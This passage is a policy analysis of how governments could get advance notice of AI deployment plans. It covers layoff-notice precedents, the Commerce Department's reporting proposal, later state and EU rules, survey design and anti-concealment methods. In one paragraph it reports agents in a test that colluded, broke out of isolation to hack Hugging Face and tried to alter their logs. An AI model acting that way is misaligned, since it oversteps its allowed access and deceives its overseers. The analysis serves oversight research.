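Krolikowski and Lunsford then tested whether the notices improved forecasts of the national unemployment rate. Their benchmark was harder to beat than a no-change forecast because it already used benefit claims and the rates at which people find and lose jobs. From 2008 to 2019, adding the notices made no difference to forecasts for the current month or the next one, but it reduced the typical error by 3% six months ahead and by 5% a year ahead, from 1.33 percentage points to about 1.26. They call these gains modest, and the evidence for many of them is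 statistically weak, partly because the period contains only one recession.

The notices improve national forecasts only slightly, but they are more useful to local officials. Each notice gives the site and date of planned layoffs, so a state can send job counsellors there before anyone is laid off.

The false-alarm rate is unknown, because the act doesn't require employers to carry out the layoffs they announce. Krolikowski and Lunsford looked for news coverage of the layoffs Ohio employers announced in 2018 and often found none, either because the layoffs didn't happen or because the local press didn't report them.

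### Why the notices carry information

The act defines a covered layoff by its size and location, and the notice must give a date. An employer that gives too little notice owes each affected worker back pay and benefits for the missing days, up to 60. A needless notice can also hurt the employer, because it may suggest that the business is in trouble and prompt the best workers to leave. Employers therefore have incentives to report planned layoffs and to avoid false notices. AI companies often have neither incentive when they make public announcements.

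The WARN Act changed what employers do, though slowly. Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, used surveys of people who had lost their jobs. About 9% of those displaced in 1990–91 had received at least a month's written notice, compared with about 20% in 1992–93. The share stayed near 20% through 2022, when the data end.

Fallick and colleagues suspect that the delay had two causes. A third of employers told government researchers that they were unaware of the act's provisions or unclear about them. Workers can enforce the act only by suing, and few did so before 1991. A new reporting duty for AI companies could start just as slowly, although a regulator can more easily explain the rules to a dozen companies than to thousands.

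The required length of notice also matters. In February 2009, New York raised it from 60 days to 90, and the median notice there soon rose from about 60 days to about 90. There was no such increase in Illinois, where the requirement stayed at 60 days. By contrast, Fallick and colleagues found no clear effect from state laws that extended the notice requirement to somewhat smaller firms or layoffs.

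### What the notices miss

The WARN Act applies to firms with at least 100 workers, which account for 60 to 67% of employment, but its notices cover only about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs and dismissals. Many of the other layoffs are too small to qualify. Even among mass layoffs and plant closings, a 2003 government estimate found that only about a quarter fell under the act. Employers gave notice of about a third of those, or about one in twelve of all mass layoffs and closings.

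The one-third rule exempts some large layoffs. For example, a factory with 1,500 workers can lay off 400 of them without notice. But employers can't always avoid giving notice by splitting a layoff into smaller ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that several layoffs within 90 days can count together.

Some employers report more than federal law requires. About 40% of the notices concern fewer than 50 workers, partly because some states have stricter rules and partly because employers are confused about the law.

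Notices also come late when the cause is sudden. The median notice before 2020 was usually about 60 days, but it fell to seven days in September 2001 and to roughly zero in March 2020. The act allows shorter notice when business circumstances change unexpectedly. A sudden advance in AI or a rival's surprise release could similarly shorten the notice before a deployment.

The act also makes an exception for a struggling company that is seeking money and believes a notice would deter funders. Employers may have good reason to stay silent about uncertain plans. Before possible federal budget cuts in January 2013, the government encouraged its contractors not to issue notices because any layoffs were still speculative. An AI company could also call a release speculative if it depends on the next round of safety tests, as the release of GPT-6.1 Astra did.

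### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed something similar for AI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, wanted companies to report every quarter on what they planned to do in the next six months. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to report if it planned either of two things:

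- a training run using more than 10^26 computational operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with connections between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second

A cluster just above the second threshold could complete a training run at the first threshold in under 12 days at its full theoretical speed, though clusters run slower in practice. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

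The company would first report in a short email. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The questions would have to cover the company's current and planned work on developing powerful models, the physical and digital security around that work, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The bureau could also ask about other safety or national security matters. The company would have seven days to clarify its answers.

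A large training run suits advance reporting because it comes well before a release. It also meets Armstrong's conditions for a useful statement of plans better than most AI decisions do, since it is expensive and the company has to reserve computing capacity for it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of current training runs at three months or more. A company that reported a run three months before it began could therefore give at least six months' warning of the finished model.

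That warning would contain little information about deployment. The required questions covered how a company would train and protect a model, but not when it would release the model or what its own staff would let the model do. The bureau could have added questions on those points, but it said its main purpose was to learn whether AI models would be available, safe and reliable enough for the defence industry.

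### Objections to the proposal

Much of the argument was about how often companies should report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the department had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The technology trade group CCIA (2024) wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, reports that Anthropic also asked for reports every six months and more time to answer.

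Less frequent reports would have made the warnings much less reliable. The table shows the share of training runs a company would report before they began, assuming runs start evenly through the year and each report still covers the next six months.

| Company decides on the run | Quarterly reports | Twice a year | Once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month before it starts | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 months before | 100% | 50% | 25% |
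| 6 months or more before | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If annual reports covered only the next six months, half of all runs would begin without warning, even if the company had planned them years ahead. A longer window would fix that, but it wouldn't help with decisions made at short notice.

Cost is a weak reason to require reports only once a year. The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is about eight weeks' work for one employee. Companies that can afford such training runs could afford this even if the true figure were several times higher.

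The threshold is harder to defend. Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that counting computation could miss highly capable models while burdening open-source projects. The first problem gets worse as better training methods let companies reach the same capability with less computation. The department planned to update the thresholds, but it would first have to learn about those methods. A company could also avoid reporting by planning a run just below the threshold.

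Other critics objected to the rule's legal basis. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information for national defence. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called this an abuse of the law and said the rule could stifle innovation and threaten companies' proprietary information. Bullock thought a legal challenge would probably fail because the act defines national defence very broadly, but conceded that the government had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of an industry.

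OpenAI asked the department to limit its use of the information and to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Bullock therefore expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration dropped it.

The next administration repealed the 2023 executive order behind the proposal, as the law firm Jenner & Block notes in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Commerce had not finalized the rule by then, so there are no quarterly reports to compare with what companies later did. The department had already sent companies a mandatory one-time survey in January 2024, but answers to such surveys are confidential.

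### The rules in late 2026

Several later rules apply to the same companies. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | What, and to whom | When | Penalty | Plans or existing models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Usually every three months | Up to $1 million per violation | Mostly existing models |
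| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Reports that include internal use, to a new state office | Regularly, from 2027 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Mostly existing models |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Notice that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, to the European Commission | Within two weeks of the company knowing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly plans, but only for training |
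| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | A report on each of their most powerful models, including expected uses, to the EU's AI Office | Generally by the time the model goes on the EU market | None of its own, but signing helps show compliance with the act | Both |
| US framework of June 2026 | Companies that volunteer | Access to the model, for the federal government | Up to 30 days before release | None for declining | A finished model with a planned release |

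The EU's notification rule comes closest to the Commerce proposal, and its threshold is a tenth as high. A company often knows before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, so the Commission may hear about it months before release. But the Commission learns only that a large model is coming.

The EU code is the only one of these rules that explicitly covers future use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the code's requirement to describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used". The description must cover the model's part in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. It could warn of later uses, but the report may arrive only when the model goes on sale, and staff may have used the model for months by then. Anthropic said its Mythos model was widely used internally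 during the later stages of development.

California's summaries cover internal use, but the state may receive them after that use begins. If a company files every three months and starts using a new model internally the day after filing, almost three months can pass before the next summary. If start dates are spread evenly between filings, the average delay is about six weeks. The law therefore provides useful regular monitoring but doesn't guarantee any lead time. California also requires a public report on each new model, but a company can publish it on the day of release.

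The American framework gives the government a chance to test a model, which is more useful than a description of it. But 30 days is about as much notice as OpenAI gave the public before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also questions whether the arrangement is as voluntary as the order behind it states. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Companies may hand over models early for fear of similar treatment, even though the framework itself has no penalty.

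None of the five rules requires a company to tell a government before giving an AI agent new permissions on the company's own servers. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say existing compulsory reports either don't cover automated AI research adequately or don't specify what companies should measure.

### Proposals to disclose internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose a standard set of questions about the models companies use for their own research and operations. The questions also cover publicly available models, because letting a model change the company's training code is no less risky after the model is released.

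Their questions cover all five of the things that determine how dangerous a deployment is:

- **Capability:** How do the models score on tests of AI research and engineering?
- **Autonomy:** Do they usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- **Permissions:** Which uses does the company prohibit, such as putting code into live systems unsupervised?
- **Scale:** What share of the company's computing for running models goes to internal use, and roughly how many employees have access?
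- **Safeguards:** Who or what monitors the models, and has the company tried to fool those monitors?

Another question is what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A fall in that share from one report to the next would be a useful warning even if the company never announced a plan. But almost all the questions are about the present. To get advance notice, a regulator would also have to ask for forecasts, such as the share of changes that experts will review in three months.

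Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is improving, what incidents have occurred, and how companies decide whether to extend a system's internal use. The last item is the closest to a deployment plan, because governments could ask a company with a written procedure to notify them whenever it starts such a review. The list has some support inside the industry, since the paper's contributors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

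The think tank IFP similarly wants companies to publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and Congress to pass a law on transparency about risk management and incidents. It also proposes setting thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, the government would encourage companies to shift staff and computing towards safer work. This policy would need reports that arrive before a threshold is crossed, or at least very soon after.

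Reports could go out of date quickly. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, an average of 5 percentage points a month. At that rate, a quarterly report could be 15 points out of date just before the next one, and an annual report might miss the whole change.

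Standard reports could also help settle factual disagreements. IFP notes that Anthropic's measurements suggested capabilities had begun to improve faster with its Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic saw the change earlier or measured something different.

### Secrecy, leaks and burden

The strongest reason for requiring reports is that harm can occur before a product reaches customers. Chan and colleagues describe the incident at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI. The company had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from each other. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

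Advance notice might not have prevented this. OpenAI would presumably have reported a planned test in a closed environment, which sounds safer than many ordinary deployments. An inspector would have had more to question if the company had reported what the agents were permitted to do and how it had tested the barriers around them.

Outside scrutiny can uncover such weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher from the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But this example also shows why companies worry about leaks, since a detailed report on how a company watches its agents would help hackers, and perhaps a misbehaving AI system, avoid being caught.

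Reporting could also expose companies' commercial secrets. Figures on how they divide their computing power could reveal a new training run long before release, and a description of how they use AI could give competitors ideas. Publishing a sharp rise in internal use might lead rivals to automate faster, increasing the risk the reports are meant to reduce.

Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries, delaying some details and sending the most sensitive information to regulators or auditors in confidence. This would address most of the commercial concerns, as long as the recipients can keep the information confidential. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. Its proposal promised confidentiality, but according to the Federal Register text, the president can allow disclosure if secrecy would harm national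 defence. A single office holding every leading company's training plans and security measures would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

Confidentiality doesn't help a company that fears the regulator's own reaction. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that officials may dislike what they read, and that companies may worry about this. Such a company has a reason to describe its plans vaguely or to call a deployment a test. Employers have less room to mislead in layoff notices because workers notice when they lose their jobs and can sue. When an AI company widens an agent's access to its servers, people outside the company may never find out, so a regulator would need inspections or access to records to check the report.

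The burden on companies depends on what they have to measure. Reporting how many employees can use a model takes little work, while running difficult tests on every internal version could take a lot of computing and staff time. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They think this is manageable because companies already run many of the same tests before a release. A notice that staff will start using a new model next month would take less work because it requires no tests.

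## How a survey of AI deployment plans could be designed and tested

Deployers and AI companies need separate surveys. There are too many deployers to question them all, but a random sample can show how many are about to give AI agents more freedom. AI companies are few enough that a regulator should try to question every one.

The deployer survey might follow 5,000 organisations for several years, with banks, hospitals and software firms overrepresented because their agents can do more damage. Surveying the same organisations repeatedly lets researchers calculate how often stated plans are carried out. If 2% of the organisations start a certain use within six months, that gives 100 starts, enough to estimate roughly how often those that report a 30% chance of starting go on to do so. The questions should go to whoever grants agents access to accounts and servers. A random group should get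 no questions in the first round, in case asking about a use encourages it.

At each AI company, the regulator would separately question an executive who can change the release date and a technical manager who knows the latest test results. Replies would have to be compulsory, since only five of nine companies filled in the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026. Until replies are compulsory, the regulator should record a missing reply as missing, not as a "no".

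### Five questions

These sample questions assume a survey in January 2027. Each asks for a probability from 0 to 100.

**For deployers:**

1. What is the chance that, by 30 June 2027, your organisation will let an AI agent send payments of more than $1,000 without a person approving each one?
2. What is the chance that, by 30 June 2027, your organisation will let an AI agent change software that customers are using without a person reviewing each change?

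**For AI companies:**

3. What is the chance that, by 30 June 2027, at least 100 of your employees will be using an unreleased model that beats your best public model on a named test of AI research?
4. What is the chance that, by 30 June 2027, you will let an AI agent change the code that trains your next model without a human expert reviewing each change?
5. If at least 100 employees start using a new model by 30 June 2027, what is the chance that outside testers will have finished testing it first?

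Respondents answer the same follow-up after each question: "What event or test result would change your answer by 20 points or more?" A bank might write that it would drop its plan if its insurer refused to cover AI agents' mistakes. The regulator could then watch insurers as well as the bank.

Question 5 is conditional, so it counts only if the employees start using a new model. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional questions because officials often ignore forecasts that don't show how a decision would change the outcome. A low answer to question 5 suggests arranging the outside tests earlier.

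Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, found that stated intentions predicted purchases well when combined with other explanatory variables. The deployer survey should therefore record each organisation's size, industry and current use of agents.

Companies change their plans between surveys, so they also need a way to update their answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest a new report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, but admit that such changes may be frequent, which could lead companies to rush their reports. A simpler rule would require a one-line update whenever an answer changes by 20 points.

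### Scoring the answers

In July, two assessors would separately check payment logs, change logs and access records to decide whether each event had happened. If they often disagreed about a question, its wording would need fixing before the next round.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The three answers below are invented.

| Answer | Did it happen? | Brier score |
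|---|---|---|
| A bank gives question 1 a 90% chance | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| An AI company gives question 3 a 20% chance | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Another AI company gives question 4 a 10% chance | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The average score is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% each time. One confident mistake outweighed two good answers. Penalizing confident mistakes this heavily suits an early-warning system, for which failing to anticipate a rollout is the worst kind of error, but it also means that three answers are far too few to judge a respondent.

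*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) notes that the Brier score makes honesty the best strategy for people who want the best score they can expect. If a respondent believes the chance is *p* but reports *r*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The respondent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *r* equals *p*. A company that believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, but 0.46 if it reports 20%.

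This argument holds only if the respondent can't affect the outcome. AI companies can, so a reward for accuracy would have favoured releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The regulator should therefore use the scores only to decide how far to trust and correct later answers. That avoids a dangerous incentive, but companies then need another reason to answer honestly.

### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose twelve AI companies each report twice a year, and three of the 24 reports precede a risky rollout. Before anyone reads the answers, the chance that a given report precedes one is 3 in 24, or 12.5%. A report counts as an alarm if any answer is above a set threshold. The survey has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. All of these numbers are invented, and the fractions below are averages over many years.

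| | Honest answers | Concealment halves the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 70% of 3 = 2.1 | 35% of 3 = 1.05 |
| False alarms | 20% of 21 = 4.2 | 20% of 21 = 4.2 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 33% | 20% |
| Reports without an alarm | 17.7 | 18.75 |
| Risky rollouts among them | 0.9 | 1.95 |
| Risk after no alarm | 5% | 10% |

If respondents answered honestly, the regulator would investigate about six alarms a year and find that two were correct. That is a reasonable use of its time if an investigation starts with a phone call. A report without an alarm would also be informative, because it would lower the estimated risk from 12.5% to about 5%.

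Concealment weakens this reassurance more than it weakens the alarms. An alarm still raises the estimated risk from 12.5% to 20%, which is enough to justify a call. But the absence of an alarm now lowers it only to about 10%, so it provides little information. A regulator that suspects concealment should keep acting on alarms but shouldn't relax when there are none. The companies with the most to hide may also be planning the most dangerous rollouts, in which case even the 10% estimate is too low.

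Testing for concealment would be slow, because three risky rollouts a year would give the regulator only six cases after two years. If the survey's true hit rate were 35%, it would still have about a 12% chance of catching at least four of the six, for an apparent hit rate of about 70% or more. The deployer survey can provide evidence much sooner, but deployers may have different reasons to mislead.

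### Confidentiality and deniability

Confidentiality is the simplest remedy, and some evidence suggests that it gets companies to share sensitive information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which the companies had no right to veto.

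The companies could still redact or anonymise their own information and leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The option to leave silently probably made it easier for companies to join, but a warning system shouldn't offer it, because a company's withdrawal just before a risky rollout would be a useful signal.

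A promise of confidentiality may not be enough for employees who fear for their jobs. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a survey method that hides the truth even from the interviewer. As Warner, in *Randomized Response*, describes it, the respondent spins a hidden spinner that picks one of two opposite statements, and says only whether the chosen statement is true. Suppose the spinner picks "My organisation has this plan" 75% of the time and "My organisation does not have this plan" 25% of the time. If a share π of organisations has the plan, the share answering yes is

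0.75π + 0.25(1 − π).

So if 35% answer yes, 20% have the plan, but nobody can tell which ones.

The randomness makes the estimate less precise. In one of Warner's examples, about 400 people must answer this way to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. With 2,000 deployers and a true share of 20%, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. With twelve AI companies it would be about 28 points, which makes the estimate useless.

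The method also fails if people ignore the spinner. An employee who has no plan to report but is told by the spinner to answer yes may say no to be safe. If enough people do this, a yes suggests that the employee really does have a plan to report, so nobody wants to give one. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024) reports that, in theory, randomised response is no better than asking directly when people fear retaliation, although it did better than expected in laboratory experiments.

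A computer can add the false answers instead. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this in a phone survey of 2,245 garment workers in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). For some workers, the system automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a manager who saw a leaked complaint couldn't know whether the worker had made it. Reports of physical harassment nearly quadrupled from 1.5%, and reports of threats rose by 45% from 9.9%. Leaving workers' teams and supervisors out of the records had no significant effect.

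The same approach could work in a survey of an AI company's staff. Suppose 200 employees say whether they expect an agent to get access to live servers by June, and a computer changes 40 randomly chosen answers to yes. If the final count is 56, then 16 of the other 160 employees said yes, or 10%. The method is better at detecting plans that many employees know about than plans known only to a few managers. If only three people know about a plan, their answers are hard to distinguish from the 40 automatic ones.

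Deniability would also do little to make the companies' own replies more honest. It protects an employee because an employer may hesitate to punish someone who might be innocent. A regulator would investigate every yes anyway, so a company with something to hide would still want to answer no.

### Prelec's truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. His "Bayesian truth serum" asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

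ln(share who gave the answer ÷ geometric mean of the shares people predicted).

If everyone predicts that 20% will say yes and 30% do, each yes answer scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, and each no answer scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13.

The method works because people treat their own situation as evidence about others. Someone who cheats on taxes tends to give a higher estimate of how common cheating is than an honest taxpayer does. The cheat therefore expects the group to underestimate cheating, which makes a truthful "yes" the answer most likely to be more common than the group predicted.

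In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the truth serum on questionnaires in which a third of the names and terms were made up. In the first experiment, with 133 people, some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Without the truth serum, this payment led people to claim more made-up items. When people could win $25 by having a truth-serum score in the top third, they claimed fewer made-up items than the control group, even if they were also getting the 10 cents.

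AI companies are a much harder case because there are so few of them. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) show that the method can reward lying in a small group. In their example with three people, one person expects a score of −0.45 for answering honestly but 0.30 for lying about their own answer. The number of people needed to make honesty the better choice depends on what respondents believe about each other, which the organisers don't know.

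A dozen companies can be too few when the plan is rare. Suppose companies think there is a 70% chance that 5% of them have a certain plan, and a 30% chance that 30% do. In the version of the formula that Witkowski and Parkes use, a company without the plan should expect an average score per comparison with another company of about −0.07 for an honest no and 0.20 for a false yes. This version adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With so few real answers, the extra yes makes a rare answer look surprisingly common. In a very large group, the honest no would score higher, at about 0.01 compared with −0.44 for the false yes.

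Witkowski and Parkes also developed a version for yes-or-no questions that rewards honesty with as few as three respondents. But respondents may still coordinate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that, under the original truth serum, people can earn more by colluding than by being honest. A dozen companies whose executives know each other could easily collude.

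The rewards are also much too small. A $25 prize can outweigh 10 cents per item, but no research budget is large enough to outweigh a month's lead over a rival. The regulator also rarely needs a method designed for questions with no checkable answer, because it can eventually check most deployments.

### Outside forecasts and audits

Independent forecasters could answer the same questions about each company. They have no plans to hide, but they know less than the companies do. Sarma and colleagues point out that skilled forecasters often lack knowledge of AI, while AI researchers often lack forecasting skill, and that nobody knows which matters more for predicting when AI will match people at most work. The survey's questions suit skilled forecasters better than that prediction does, because they have short deadlines and clear outcomes.

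The regulator could use a large gap between the two forecasts to decide which companies to audit first. If outsiders put the chance of a rollout at 60% and the company puts it at 5%, the company may know that the project has failed, or it may be hiding the project.

To catch concealment, auditors would have to look for documents from before the company's answer, such as an approved launch date or a request to give an agent access to servers. A wrong forecast is not enough, because a company that says 10% and then goes ahead may have changed its mind. A long record of forecasts can also raise suspicion. If a company gave ten events a 10% chance each and six of them happened, the probability of at least that many happening would be about one in 7,000, assuming the estimates were accurate and the events were independent.

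Let *d* be the chance that the regulator detects concealment, *F* the penalty, and *G* what the company gains by concealing its plan. A company that cares only about its average profit expects to lose *d* × *F*, so honesty pays when

*d* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose concealment is worth $20 million to a company, perhaps because it avoids a month's delay. If the regulator audits a third of all reports and each audit finds 90% of concealed plans, the chance of detection, *d*, is 30%. The penalty must exceed about $67 million to deter the company. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if the regulator caught every concealed plan. A penalty of 3% of turnover, the EU AI Act's maximum for developers of general-purpose models, would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. That would be enough even if *d* were only 7%.

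Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because a written record could embarrass them later. But a false report can only embarrass a company if someone finds out that it is false, and Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can check what it says.

The regulator can also reduce *G*. Companies have a strong reason to hide their plans if they expect an honest report to trigger an automatic delay, but less reason if it usually leads to a few questions and some extra tests. Keeping the answers from rivals also helps. Of these remedies, audits with large penalties are the most promising for AI companies, while confidentiality and computer-added answers are better suited to their staff.

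### Side effects

Published plans, like published reports of internal use, could lead rivals to automate faster. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar effect in the chip industry, where Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady pace, became a target that companies felt they had to meet to avoid falling behind.

Publishing only totals would still give companies some information about their rivals' plans. If the regulator announces that two of twelve companies plan a certain rollout, each of those two learns that exactly one rival has the same plan. Delaying publication until the six months are over would make the figures less useful to rivals, and the regulator would still have the answers in time.

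Totals like these may also raise antitrust questions. Competition authorities worry when rivals share future plans, because this makes it easier for the rivals to coordinate without an open agreement. The risk is smaller if companies report only to a government office that doesn't pass the information on. A survey run by an industry group would need more care, particularly if companies used the results to agree on delays. Such delays might make AI safer, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products.

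Answering the survey could also make companies more committed to their plans. A manager who has told the government that a release is 90% likely may find it harder to cancel after a bad test. The follow-up question should help, because a company that has written down which test result would stop the release can cancel it without seeming to break its word. The regulator should also make clear that it won't penalise companies for changing their plans.

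Charnock and colleagues warn that companies under pressure to publish details of their internal rules may examine those rules less closely, to avoid finding something they would have to disclose. Companies could also point to rivals with weaker rules to justify their own. Both risks are further reasons to keep detailed answers confidential.

### Other signals

A regulator could also watch what companies do. The table compares the survey with five other signals.

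| Signal | Possible lead time | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of plans | Up to six months | Planned permissions, approval rules and safeguards | Concealed or unplanned rollouts |
| Computing purchases | Often more than a year | Growth in capacity | What the capacity is for |
| Job advertisements | Unknown | What kind of work a firm wants to start | Uses that need no new staff |
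| Published tools for agents | Perhaps several months | New things agents can do | Private tools |
| Usage data | None before first use | What people really do with AI | Plans |
| Evaluations before release | Often a month or less | What a model can do | How customers will use it |

Published tools are the most interesting addition, because they can reveal uses that survey writers haven't thought of. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools that connect agents to other software through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The number of public packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A regulator that saw this rise early could have added a question about payments to its survey.

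Unofficial tools for AI agents sometimes appear well before the big companies offer the same feature. Someone published a tool connecting agents to Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. This is a single example chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often a new tool would give a false alarm.

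Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because Stein couldn't see whether anyone ran the tools after downloading them. By the end of the study, about half of downloads were of general-purpose tools, such as ones that let an agent control a web browser. An agent can use a browser to read the news or to empty a bank account, so these downloads don't show much about risk. The data also exclude companies' private tools, and Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools as they need them. Stein recommends the method mainly for early exploration, followed by surveys, interviews and usage data.

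Usage data measure what people do, which can differ from what they say. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. It also reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Figures like these would show a regulator that use is spreading, but only after the spread has begun. The AI company also decides which data to release.

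Job advertisements might appear earlier. A bank that advertises for someone to run AI payment agents is probably planning to deploy them. But a firm may never fill the job, or may hire the same specialist to keep agents under control. Researchers would have to compare past advertisements with later deployments before relying on the advertisements.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing and investment among the more reliable signals of AI progress, but note that computing power alone isn't enough to produce capable AI. Evaluations are better at showing what a particular model can do. Most evaluations take place shortly before release, but METR designed its pilot to be repeated at regular intervals regardless of releases, so that it would cover models that only staff can use. Repeated evaluations would complement questions 3 to 5, because the evaluators could check some of the companies'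 answers.

Combining signals would be especially valuable if companies conceal their plans. Suppose a second signal, such as usage data, has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and its errors are unrelated to the survey's. If companies answered honestly, alarms from both would raise the estimated risk from 12.5% to 60%. If concealment halved the survey's hit rate, the estimate would fall to about 10% when the survey alone was used and raised no alarm, and to about 5% when both were used and neither raised one. The second signal would restore most of the reassurance lost to concealment.

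The errors may be related, though. A company that hides an internal deployment from the survey can also keep its tools private and withhold its usage data, so the regulator would still need audits or direct access to the models to check internal use.
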